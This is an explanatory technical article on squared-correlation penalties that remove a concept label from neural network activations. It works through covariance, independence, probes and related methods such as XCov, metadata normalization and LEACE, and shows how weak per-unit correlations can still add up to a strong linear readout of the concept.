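# Squared-correlation penalties on neural activations: what they remove and what nonlinear dependence they miss

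## Units, labels, correlation and independence

A squared-correlation penalty is a term that engineers add to a neural network's training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, to stop the network's internal units from tracking a chosen concept. The penalty is the sum or average, over the units, of the squared correlation between each unit's output and a label that marks the concept. Training then favours networks in which no single unit correlates much with the label. However, a layer can still hold plenty of information about the concept when the penalty is close to zero, because correlation measures only linear relationships and the penalty treats each unit separately.

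### One layer of a text classifier

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a...*, uses a small neural network to classify texts. A ready-made language model first turns each text into a list of numbers, which the classifier passes through five layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, and every layer but the last then applies a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer produces eight scores, one for each yes/no question about the text, such as whether it mentions a country.

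The output of the third layer has 64 coordinates, called units (also "neurons" or "channels"). The number that unit $j$ produces for a text $x$ is its activation, $h_j(x)$, and the 64 activations form the activation vector $h(x)$. The concept label $c$ is the recorded answer to the country question, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Suppose one of the 64 units fires on country names, with a high activation for "Denmark votes on Tuesday" and a low one for "The recipe needs two eggs". Similar units turn up in large language models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists single neurons in OLMo-7B that activate most strongly on Denmark, Egypt or Thailand, though it reports that the selection was unsystematic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about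 the capital of the state containing Dallas, and identifies two neurons tied to Texas. Suppressing both made the model name the capital of a different state.

Many neurons are polysemantic, which *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines as responding to a mixture of distinct concepts. Many units can also carry information about the same concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports neurons that activate on French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in a network with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger network presumably had other units that carried much the same information.

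### Covariance and Pearson correlation

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For unit $j$ and the label, over $N$ texts, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\,n}-\bar h_j\right)\left(c^{\,n}-\bar c\right),$$

where the bars stand for averages. The list of these covariances for all 64 units is the cross-covariance between the layer and the label. The Pearson correlation divides each covariance by the two standard deviations:

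$$r_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,c)}{\sigma_{h_j}\,\sigma_c}.$$

The correlation always lies between −1 and 1. For example, the country unit might produce 3 for "Kenya reopens its border", 2 for "Denmark votes on Tuesday", 1 for "The recipe needs two eggs" and 0 for "My bus came late". The label is 1 for the first two texts, which name a country, and 0 for the other two. The average activation is 1.5 and the average label is 0.5. The products of the deviations from these averages are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and the covariance is their average, 0.5. Dividing it by the product of the standard deviations, about 1.12 and 0.5, gives a correlation of about 0.89, and the squared correlation is 0.8.

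The division matters once the quantity becomes a training penalty. If the network scales this unit's activations down by a factor of ten, the covariance drops to 0.05 while the correlation stays at 0.89. The network can therefore reduce a covariance penalty by shrinking activations, without removing any information about the label. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a different penalty on hidden layers and fixes it with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit to a standard spread.

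With a yes/no label the covariance has a simpler reading. Write $p$ for the share of texts that mention a country, $m_1$ for the unit's average activation on those texts and $m_0$ for its average on the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,c)=p(1-p)(m_1-m_0).$$

In the example this is 0.25 × (2.5 − 0.5), which is again 0.5. Zero correlation means only that the two averages are equal.

### Independence

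Independence is the much stronger condition that the activations carry no information of any form about the label. Formally, for every set $A$ of possible activation vectors,

$$P(h\in A,\; c=1)=P(h\in A)\,P(c=1).$$

For the classifier, independence requires the activation vectors to have the same distribution on texts with a country and texts without one. The averages, spreads, extremes and patterns in which units fire together must all match.

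People who want to remove a concept from a layer usually want the layer's activations to be independent of the concept's label, so that their distribution is the same for both label values. Independence implies zero correlation, because identical distributions have identical averages, but the reverse is not true. When the penalty reaches zero on the 64-unit layer, each unit has the same average activation for both label values, but the two distributions can still differ in other ways.

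### Probes and AUC

No one can confirm independence directly from a finite sample of 64-dimensional vectors, so researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the label from the finished activations, and test it on examples it was not trained on. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used the word for classifiers that do not affect the network's training and measure only how well a linear boundary separates the classes at a given layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum $w\cdot h+b$ and turns it into a probability. Fitting it is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron), adds one or more hidden layers and can use products, magnitudes and other nonlinear functions of the activations.

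Probes are usually scored by AUC, also written AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the ranking, so in the four-text example the country unit alone has an AUC of 1, since both country texts outrank both others, even though its correlation is 0.89. If activations and label are independent, every probe has an expected AUC of 0.5 on new examples. But an AUC of 0.5 does not establish independence, because a different kind of probe, or the same kind trained on more data, might score higher.

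Researchers often omit that last qualification. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that they commonly take low probe performance to mean that the property is absent from the representation. How far that inference holds depends on the probe, and researchers disagree about which kind to use. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points to evidence that richer probes recover information that a linear readout misses; probing for sentence structure already requires quadratic functions. By contrast, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) favours linear probes because a flexible probe may solve the task itself, which would obscure what the layer contributes. That objection matters when studying how a network organises information, but it has little force when testing whether information is gone, because a probe that succeeds on unseen texts can only have got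 the answer from the activations.

In ordinary networks, it often matters little whether a probe is linear or nonlinear. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two on 12 pairings of model and dataset, and their AUCs never differed by more than 0.01. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), replacing a linear probe with a network of 128 hidden units gained 0.037 on average. But neither study trained its models to suppress a linear readout. A correlation penalty specifically targets the linear part of the signal, so a small gap between probes in ordinary models is poor evidence that the gap will be small in penalised ones.

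A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not whether the network uses that information for its decisions, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses.

### What disentangling means, and who wants it

In representation learning, disentangling means encoding separate factors of variation, such as a face's identity and its expression, in separate parts of the activation vector. In work on correlation penalties, it means more narrowly that a chosen group of units should carry no information about a chosen label, while the network still performs its task. The penalty is applied during training, whereas concept erasure edits activations after training.

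Much of the demand for removing labels comes from work on bias. Klochkov and colleagues describe image classifiers that relied on gender to recognise an apron and on race to recognise a ping-pong ball. They also give a less sensitive example, a classifier that identifies an animal by its usual background and makes mistakes when the background changes. In each case, the label to remove happens to accompany the right answer in the training data.

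Medical imaging has a similar problem with confounders, which are variables that influence both the image and the diagnosis. Age is a typical confounder because it changes how a brain scan looks and how likely the patient is to have dementia. A network can then score well by estimating age, but fail on a group of patients who are all the same age. Removing age from the activations would force the network to find signs of the disease itself, if those signs can be separated from the effects of age.

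Other researchers want to control how a network reaches an answer. The LessWrong post describes an attempt to reserve three of the 64 units for the country concept and clear it from the other 61, so that editing the three would change the classifier's answer about countries and leave its other answers alone. Interpretability is a related motive, because an auditor can read off or switch off a concept that sits in a few known units, as Arora and colleagues did with the Texas neurons, but not one that also leaks into dozens of others.

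### From redundant units to unwanted labels

The belief that a good code contains little redundancy is older than deep learning. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues, 2016) traces it to Horace Barlow's 1961 account of perception and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 proposal to train units so that none can be predicted from the rest of the layer.

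The direct ancestor of the penalty on labels is the cross-covariance penalty, or XCov, of Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*. They worked with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They split the code in two. One part, $\hat y$, had to predict the image's class. The other part, the latent units $z$, was free to hold whatever else the reconstruction needed. To the losses for reconstruction and classification they added

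$$C=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(\hat y_i^{\,n}-\bar{\hat y}_i\right)\left(z_j^{\,n}-\bar z_j\right)\right]^2,$$

which is half the sum of squared covariances between every class output and every latent unit, computed over a batch of images. Batches as small as 50 were enough.

In their test on faces, the code had 7 outputs for facial expression and 793 latent units. After training with the penalty, they could swap the expression outputs, rebuild the image, and get the same person with a new expression. Without the penalty the swap had no effect, because hundreds of latent units also carried information about expression and the decoder used those instead. With fewer than ten latent units the penalty was unnecessary, though training became much harder. Cheung and colleagues judged these results by looking at the pictures, which are good evidence that the decoder came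 to rely on the expression outputs but weaker evidence that the latent units no longer held any trace of expression. Checking that would have taken a probe. The method is still in use. *scCBGM* (2026) applies a squared cross-covariance penalty to single-cell data to keep known biological concepts separate from unknown factors, and its proof covers only first-order covariance.

Cogswell and colleagues used similar algebra for a different purpose, to reduce overfitting, the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Their DeCov penalty, first circulated in 2015, sums the squared covariances between all pairs of units in a layer, leaves out each unit's variance, and needs no label. On the image collection CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on new images from 75.2% to 79.7% and shrank the gap from 24.8 to 9.1 percentage points. Yan and colleagues later added a decorrelation term of this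 general kind when tuning language models to human preferences.

Penalties on pairs of units and penalties on units and labels act on different entries of a covariance table. For the text classifier, the table has a row and a column for each of the 64 units and a 65th for the country label. DeCov acts on the 2,016 distinct pairs of units, and a unit-to-label penalty acts on the 64 entries that link a unit to the label. Reducing one set of covariances doesn't necessarily reduce the other. For example, a unit that fires on every country name adds nothing to the DeCov penalty if it is uncorrelated with the other units, and two units that duplicate each other add nothing to a unit-to-label penalty if neither correlates with the label. Only unit-to-label penalties target a concept. XCov is one of these, but it uses the network's predicted class instead of the recorded one. *Forced to Learn* (2017)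 describes both XCov and DeCov and makes the same distinction.

Research on fair classification separately developed unit-to-label terms and applied them to the model's output. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) aimed to train classifiers that give positive decisions to different groups at similar rates. These rates are hard to optimise directly, so the paper instead limited the covariance between a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary. For standard linear classifiers, this keeps the training problem convex. The covariance is only a proxy, because two groups can have the same average signed distance from the boundary and still receive positive decisions at different rates.

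In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) penalised correlation instead of covariance in a Google system that flagged content for breaking a product policy. The penalty was the absolute correlation between the model's prediction and group membership, computed only over examples that did not break the policy. Without the penalty, the neural network wrongly flagged one group's content 1.44 times as often as everyone else's. With it, the ratio fell to 1.05. They also tried an adversary, a second model that tries to predict the group from the main network's last hidden layer while the main network is trained to prevent this. The adversary brought the ratio to 1.04 but was harder to train reliably. Beutel and colleagues note that minimising the correlation does not provably minimise the gap in errors.

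Their penalty was also applied to a classifier's output, which is easier to handle than a hidden layer. The output is a single number, so one correlation captures its entire linear relationship with the label. In a hidden layer, the network can combine 64 activations in many ways, and 64 separate correlations don't account for those combinations.

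## How the penalty is computed and what it does to one unit

With a squared-correlation penalty on the 64-unit layer, the training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64} r_j^2,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's ordinary loss on its eight questions, $r_j$ is the correlation between unit $j$ and the country label, and $\lambda$ is a weight that sets how much the penalty counts. Squaring makes positive and negative correlations equally costly and keeps each term between 0 and 1. Networks learn from small random samples called batches, and the software computes $r_j$ afresh from each batch. Some implementations sum over the units instead of averaging, which makes the penalty 64 times as strong at the same $\lambda$.

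In *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied a squared-correlation loss to an adversary's predictions rather than directly to activations. In their BR-Net, the adversary predicts a variable such as age from the whole feature vector, and the loss is the squared correlation between the predicted and true ages. They preferred this to squared error because the main network can increase squared error without limit by shifting all the adversary's predictions, which removes no information. Squared correlation can't exceed 1 and isn't changed by such shifts.

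BR-Net was tested on brain scans of 223 healthy people and 122 people with HIV. The HIV group was older on average. The squared distance correlation (dcor²) between the features and age, which is zero only if they are independent, was 0.21 in an ordinary network and 0.05 in BR-Net. Penalising the correlation between age and the classifier's output instead, following Zafar and colleagues, gave a dcor² of 0.15.

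The per-unit penalty uses each unit's activation in place of an adversary's prediction, so it needs no adversary. The LessWrong post *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* therefore uses it as a backup in case a linear adversary trains poorly or misses a single unit that tracks the country label.

### One training step

Take a batch of $n$ texts and one unit. Subtracting the unit's batch average from each activation gives the centred activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and the same operation on the labels gives $b_1,\dots,b_n$. Write $|a|$ for the length of the first list, $\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$, and $|b|$ for the length of the second. In this notation the correlation is

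$$r=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{|a|\,|b|}.$$

The software squares this number for each of the 64 units, averages the squares, multiplies the average by $\lambda$ and adds the result to the task loss. It then calculates how the loss would change with each activation, and from that, how it would change with each weight in this layer and earlier layers.

Raising the activation on text $i$ changes the numerator at the rate $b_i$ and the length $|a|$ at the rate $a_i/|a|$. It also shifts the batch average, but that effect cancels because both centred lists sum to zero. The quotient rule, with a factor of $2r$ for the square, gives

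$$\frac{\partial r^2}{\partial h_i}=\frac{2r}{|a|}\left(\frac{b_i}{|b|}-r\,\frac{a_i}{|a|}\right).$$

The bracket's second term is the best linear prediction of the scaled label from the activation, so the bracket is the error of that prediction. Training moves activations against the gradient, so for a positively correlated unit, it lowers the activation on texts whose label is higher than predicted and raises it on texts whose label is lower. The activation therefore falls on most country texts and rises on most other texts. But if a country text has an extremely high activation, training raises it further, because the text's label of 1 is lower than predicted.

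The four texts from the earlier example show both movements. The activations were 3 for Kenya, 2 for Denmark, 1 for the recipe and 0 for the bus, and the squared correlation was 0.80. The gradients are −0.08, 0.24, −0.24 and 0.08. A step of size 1 changes the first three activations to 3.08, 1.76 and 1.24. The fourth stays at 0 because the unit is off for that text, so the rectifier passes no gradient back. The squared correlation falls to 0.66. The gap between the two class averages narrows from 2 to 1.8, and the activations for the two country texts move further apart. In a real network the texts share weights, so their activations can't change this independently.

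The gradient has the factor $1/|a|$ because rescaling a unit doesn't change its correlation. Multiplying all the unit's activations by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller. The gradient also has no component along $a$, so it never pushes the activations to simply shrink or stretch.

### The gap between classes and the spread within them

For a yes/no label, two quantities and the share of positive texts determine the squared correlation. Let $d=m_1-m_0$ be the gap between the unit's two class averages, and let $s$ be the spread within a class, so that $s^2$ is the average variance inside the two classes. The covariance is $p(1-p)d$, as before, and the label's variance is $p(1-p)$. The unit's total variance is the part within classes plus the part between them, $s^2+p(1-p)d^2$. Putting these into the formula for the correlation gives

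$$r^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{s^2+p(1-p)\,d^2}.$$

| Balanced label ($p=0.5$) | Gap $d$ | Spread $s$ | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Gap halved | 0.5 | 1 | 0.059 |
| Spread doubled | 1 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Both doubled | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |

The penalty depends only on the ratio $d/s$, so it can fall either because the unit responds less to countries or because it responds more to something else. For example, a unit that fires on country names could start to fire on food and weather too, in texts of both classes. Its average response to a country would stay the same, but the extra firing would raise $s$ and lower the correlation.

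The two changes are equally effective for someone looking at this unit alone. If the activations in each class follow a bell curve, either change lowers the unit's AUC from about 0.76 to 0.64. The changes differ when other units also respond to food and weather, because a later layer can then use them to subtract that variation and recover the original signal.

### What a batch can measure

A unit that is independent of the label still shows some correlation with it in a finite batch. After subtracting the mean, $n$ activations can vary in $n-1$ independent directions, and the centered labels lie along one of them. For an independent unit, that direction holds an equal share of the activations' squared length on average, so the expected $r^2$ is $1/(n-1)$. This is about 0.016 for 64 texts and 0.004 for 256.

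A completely clean layer would therefore produce a penalty of 0.016 on batches of 64. A layer with 63 clean units and one unit with a squared correlation of 0.8 has an expected penalty of only 0.028, because the penalty averages over all 64 units. It therefore helps to monitor the largest single-unit value as well as the average.

The $r^2$ of a single unit also varies a lot between batches. In a batch of 64, roughly one clean unit in twenty has an $r^2$ above 0.06, which is about what a real gap of half the within-class spread would produce. In a 64-unit layer, that is about three units per batch. These chance correlations change sign from batch to batch, so most of their effect on training cancels out. Measuring the remaining correlation fairly requires many held-out texts. With 10,000, the expected chance value of $r^2$ is 0.0001. Pooling activations from several small batches before computing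 the correlation lowers the expected chance value, but averaging the penalty over those batches does not.

A unit that never fires in a batch has no defined correlation, since $|a|=0$ and the formula divides zero by zero. Correlations for nearly constant units are unstable for the same reason. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) examines an input with almost no variance, where a tiny perturbation dominates the covariance. Adeli and colleagues add a small constant to the standard deviation when the output does not vary. This avoids the division by zero, but adding the constant in every case would make the penalty depend partly on scale again. A unit whose standard deviation equals the constant would receive only a quarter of the proper penalty, so the constant must be far smaller than the standard deviation of any unit that matters.

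The penalty sometimes gives no gradient to units that fire rarely. If a unit with a rectifier fires on exactly one text in the batch, only that text passes a gradient back. Changing that one activation just rescales the unit and leaves the correlation unchanged, so the gradient is exactly zero. For example, a unit might fire only on Denmark, which appears in about one text in 64. With batches of 64, the unit would receive no gradient from the penalty in more than half of the batches in which it fires, even though its firing identifies a country text with certainty. Larger batches reduce this problem.

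Rare labels shrink the correlation and make its estimate noisier. If 5% of texts mention a country, a unit with $d=s=1$ has an $r^2$ of 0.045 instead of 0.20, while the chance level stays at 0.016. A batch of 64 then contains about three country texts, and a single unusual one can shift their average considerably. About 4% of batches contain no country text at all, which leaves the correlation undefined for every unit. For a label with a share of 1%, this happens in more than half of the batches. Drawing equal numbers of both classes for each batch avoids these problems. The penalty then measures correlation in an artificially balanced population, but that correlation is zero exactly when the correlation in the original population is zero.

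### Choosing the weight

A larger $\lambda$ removes more correlation and, where the task benefits from the label, lowers accuracy more. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) varied the weight of a related dependence penalty on a network that predicted crime rates of communities from 121 statistics, and found that less discrimination came with a larger prediction error. The right balance depends on how much accuracy the user will give up, which the data can't determine.

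The squared penalty also doesn't fully remove a correlation that helps the task. Its gradient is proportional to $r$, so it shrinks as the correlation approaches zero. Suppose the task loss falls at rate $g$ as one hidden unit's correlation increases. Training settles where the two gradients balance, at $2\lambda r/64=g$, or $r=32g/\lambda$. Doubling the weight $\lambda$ halves the remaining correlation, but no finite weight brings it to zero. The absolute-correlation penalty that Beutel and colleagues used has a gradient that doesn't shrink near zero, so a finite weight can hold the correlation there. However, that penalty has a sharp corner at zero, and training tends to jitter around it.

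The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the task loss, the number of units and whether the penalty is a sum or an average, so a value that works for one network won't reliably work for another. *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (2025), which constrains the dependence of predictions on continuous attributes, avoided a fixed weight because choosing one would have required a separate tuning phase.

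### Labels with several classes or continuous values

The correlation formula also works for a continuous label such as age, but it captures only a straight-line trend. It can miss dependence on an unordered label with several classes. Suppose the classifier's texts come from three equally common sources, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and a unit fires on every text from source 2 and on no others. The unit's correlation with the source number is zero, even though the unit identifies source 2 perfectly.

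The usual solution is to replace the label with one yes/no column per class and penalise the unit's correlation with each. Adding the squared correlations counts some information twice. With two classes, each column is one minus the other, so the penalty is double that of a single column. An alternative is to penalise the share of the unit's variance that lies between classes. This share is the $r^2$ of a regression on all the columns together, and it also lies between 0 and 1. For several separate variables, such as age and sex, Adeli and colleagues sum one squared correlation per variable.

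### Subtracting the label instead of penalising it

A network can also remove the correlation by direct calculation. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, built a layer, known as MDN, that regresses each unit's activations on the label and passes on only what the label doesn't explain. Their word for such labels is metadata. If $f$ holds one unit's activations and the matrix $X$ holds the labels, the layer computes

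$$\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top f,\qquad r_{\text{new}}=f-X\beta,$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ is the unit's new activation. For a yes/no label, in a regression with a constant term, the slope is just the gap $d$. In the four-text example the gap is 2, and subtracting 2 from each country text turns the activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0, 1 and 0. The correlation is now exactly zero, and there was no weight to tune.

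Unlike a network trained with a correlation penalty, the MDN layer needs the label at test time, because it subtracts 2 only from the activations for country texts. MDN also depends on a good estimate of the slope. If a small batch gave a slope of 5 instead of 2, the subtraction would produce −2, −3, 1 and 0, with a squared correlation of 0.90, higher than the original 0.80.

To limit that error, Lu and colleagues calculate $X^\top X$ once from the whole training set and estimate only the remaining term from each batch. They keep a running average of $\beta$ for use in testing. When the label is related to the task, they include the correct answer in the regression and subtract only the label's contribution.

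The main test used 2,000 artificial images in two groups. The brightness of one pair of spots was the legitimate cue, and the brightness of another spot was the metadata. Both ranged from 1 to 4 in the first group and from 3 to 6 in the second. A classifier that uses only the legitimate cue has to guess when the cue is between 3 and 4, which limits its accuracy to 83.3%. A classifier that uses both can reach 94.4%. The ordinary network scored 94.1%, so it was using the metadata almost fully.

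With MDN after the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, accuracy was 89.5% with batches of 200, 82.8% with 1,000 and 83.4% with 2,000. The dcor² between features and metadata fell from 0.181 to 0.017 and then to 0.003. The best result came from batches of 2,000, the entire data set, where the regression has no sampling error.

Results on real data were mixed. On videos of human actions, with the scene as the metadata, dcor² fell from 0.307 to 0.182 and mean average precision from 42.4% to 40.3%. On brain scans from three sources, MDN lowered the features' dcor² with the source from 0.30 to 0.06 compared with batch normalisation, and raised balanced accuracy from 45.6% to 47.5%. But accuracy changed much more within individual groups, rising from 9.6% to 41.7% on healthy controls and falling from 62.2% to 32.4% on patients with HIV and no cognitive impairment.

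Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, tackled the need for large batches. Their version, PMDN, treats $\beta$ as a set of trainable parameters that accumulate information over all batches. The name is misleading next to a correlation penalty. "Penalty" refers to an optimisation technique that merges the regression and the task into one objective:

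$$\min_{\beta,W}\; L_{\text{task}}(f-X\beta)+\lambda\,\lVert f-X\beta\rVert^2,$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights. In practice the algorithm alternates between the two parts. It first updates $\beta$ to fit the regression while the network stays fixed, and then updates the network on the task loss while $\beta$ stays fixed. The regression term therefore never changes the network's weights, and nothing directly discourages the network from producing features that correlate with the label. PMDN only subtracts the correlation afterwards.

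Vento and colleagues tested PMDN on 1,262 brain scans in four diagnostic groups, with age, sex and scanning site as the metadata. With batches of 20, PMDN reached an accuracy of 51.3%, compared with 41.2% for MDN and 48.8% for an uncorrected network. The correlation between age and the network's outputs was 0.213 with PMDN, 0.235 with MDN and 0.431 without correction. For scanning site, however, MDN left less dependence than PMDN at three of the four batch sizes. They also tested an adversary with a correlation loss like BR-Net's. Its accuracy stayed between 26% and 28%, barely above the 25% expected from always giving the same answer. Its outputs still had a correlation with age of at least 0.38, so a large loss of accuracy does not show that the dependence on metadata has been removed.

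*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained $\beta$ with recursive least squares, which updates the regression with each new example or small batch. The paper reports that PMDN's weight is very difficult to tune and that PMDN's results vary widely between runs. The new version, R-MDN, also works in vision transformers, which don't suit MDN's batch-level calculation. The paper repeats the artificial-image test with 100 runs per setting. The table gives the dcor² between features and metadata in the first of the two image groups.

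| Batch size | No correction | MDN | PMDN | R-MDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.977 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| 16 | 0.420 | 0.142 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 64 | 0.421 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| 256 | 0.416 | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| 1,024 | 0.310 | 0.003 | 0.098 | 0.015 |

With two images per batch, MDN made the features depend on the metadata far more than in the uncorrected network, presumably because it subtracted badly estimated multiples of the metadata, as in the example with a slope of 5. The same thing happened at a more realistic scale when Shah and colleagues classified sex from 10,686 brain scans of adolescents, with pubertal stage as the metadata and batches of 128. For girls, MDN raised the dcor² from 0.022 to 0.062, while PMDN lowered it to 0.011 and R-MDN to 0.009. For boys, the dcor² was lower with PMDN (0.003) than with R-MDN (0.010).

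PMDN failed in a test where the data changed during training. Shah and colleagues trained a vision transformer on skin images in five stages, with older patients in the later ones, and used age as the metadata. PMDN ended with an average dcor² of 0.26, compared with 0.09 for the uncorrected network and 0.05 for the best version of R-MDN. A slope fitted to one age range may be wrong for the next. None of these studies tested a squared-correlation penalty on individual units, so we can't tell from their results whether it would do better or worse than regression.

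## How weak correlations in single units combine

The penalty scores each unit separately, but a linear probe, like the next layer of the network, computes weighted sums of all 64. If every unit's covariance with the label is exactly zero, no weighted sum correlates with the label either. A weighted sum can still correlate with the label when the units' correlations are small but not zero, when the penalty covers only some of the units, or when the covariances are zero only on the training data.

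### When every covariance is exactly zero

The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_j w_j h_j+b,\;c\Big)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,c).$$

If every term on the right is zero, so is the total, whatever the weights.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for erasing a concept from finished activations. Activations linearly guard a label if no linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whatever convex loss is used. The paper proves that this holds if and only if every unit has zero covariance with the label, or equivalently, if every class has the same average activation vector.

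Both directions of the proof are short. Take a linear predictor and a convex loss. Within each class, the average loss is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score. If the classes share one average vector, they also share one average score, so the predictor does no better than a constant guess at that score. For the other direction, start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. With a yes/no label, that guess is the share $p$ of country texts. Giving unit $j$ a small weight changes the expected loss at the rate

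$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)\,h_j\big]=-\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,c).$$

If any covariance is nonzero, a small weight of the right sign lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess.

The theorem assumes that the activations have finite averages, every class has a probability above zero, the loss is convex and never negative, and the predictor includes a constant term. It also assumes that the label is coded as one yes/no column per class. For a continuous label such as age, the paper claims the equivalence only for squared error.

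The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy or AUC. Suppose a unit always produces 1 on texts without a country. On country texts, it produces 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise. Both averages are 1, so the covariance is zero. Yet the rule "country if the activation is below 0.5" is right on every text without a country and on 90% of those with one. Cross-entropy training doesn't find this rule, because the occasional activation of 10 raises the loss of any predictor with a nonzero slope. On a finite sample, the probe would get a tiny weight whose sign depends on chance. AUC depends only on the ranking, so the probe's AUC on new texts would be either 0.9 or 0.1. An AUC far below 0.5 is therefore a sign of remaining dependence. *LEACE* also lists "statistical parity" of linear predictors as an equivalent condition, but there the term means equal average scores, which don't guarantee equal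 rates of positive decisions.

Regressing each unit on the label and keeping the residual can reduce the unit's correlation with the label to exactly zero. *LEACE* proves that, apart from a constant shift, this is the smallest edit that removes all covariance when the label is available. The metadata normalization layer of Lu and colleagues does essentially the same thing. A squared-correlation penalty, by contrast, leaves a little correlation in each unit when the label helps the task.

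### The best weighted sum

The correlation of the best weighted sum has a closed formula. Rescale each unit and the label to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $\mathbf r$ be the list of the 64 unit correlations $r_j$, and let $C$ be the table of correlations between the units themselves. A weighted sum with weights $w$ has covariance $w^\top\mathbf r$ with the label and variance $w^\top Cw$, so its squared correlation is

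$$\frac{(w^\top \mathbf r)^2}{w^\top C w}\;\le\;\mathbf r^\top C^{-1}\mathbf r = R^2.$$

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to $C^{1/2}w$ and $C^{-1/2}\mathbf r$. The two sides are equal when $w$ is proportional to $C^{-1}\mathbf r$. The quantity $R^2$, the squared multiple correlation, is the share of the label's variance that the best linear prediction explains. (If one unit is an exact weighted sum of others, $C$ has no inverse, and the redundant unit has to be dropped first.)

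If the units are uncorrelated with each other, $C$ is the identity matrix and $R^2$ is the sum of the squared correlations, so the summed version of the penalty measures exactly what a linear readout can recover. An average squared correlation of 0.005 over the 64 units then corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.32.

Real units do correlate with each other, and then the penalty can be far from $R^2$. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared correlations, and let $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $C$, which are the variances of the rescaled layer along its narrowest and widest directions. Then

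$$\frac{S}{\mu_{\max}}\le R^2\le\frac{S}{\mu_{\min}}.$$

A layer with closely related units has directions with almost no variance, so $\mu_{\min}$ is close to zero and the upper bound is very loose. No penalty value above zero guarantees a low $R^2$ unless we also know how the units relate to each other.

For a balanced label there is a simple link between $R^2$ and probe scores, provided that the activations follow bell curves with the same spread and the same correlations in both classes. Let $D$ be the gap between the class averages of the best weighted sum, measured in within-class standard deviations. Then

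$$R^2=\frac{D^2}{4+D^2},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\Phi(D/2),\qquad \text{AUC}=\Phi(D/\sqrt2),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

### Sixty-four weak signals

Suppose each of the 64 units has a correlation of 0.1 with a balanced label, and the noise within each class is normal and independent across units. The average penalty is then 0.01, which is below the 0.016 expected by chance in batches of 64 for a layer unrelated to the label. The largest single-unit penalty is also 0.01, so checking it doesn't help. With a within-class standard deviation of 1, each unit's class averages differ by only 0.2, which gives a single-unit AUC of 0.56.

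Adding the 64 activations multiplies the gap by 64. The independent noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only eightfold. The gap is then eight times as large relative to the noise as it is for one unit. The table shows the best linear readout for layers of different widths.

| Units, each with $r=0.1$ | Average penalty | $R^2$ | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 54% | 0.56 |
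| 16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 66% | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 79% | 0.87 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 95% | 0.99 |

The $R^2$ for 64 units is lower than 0.64, the sum of the squared correlations, because each unit correlates slightly with the label, and so the units correlate slightly with each other.

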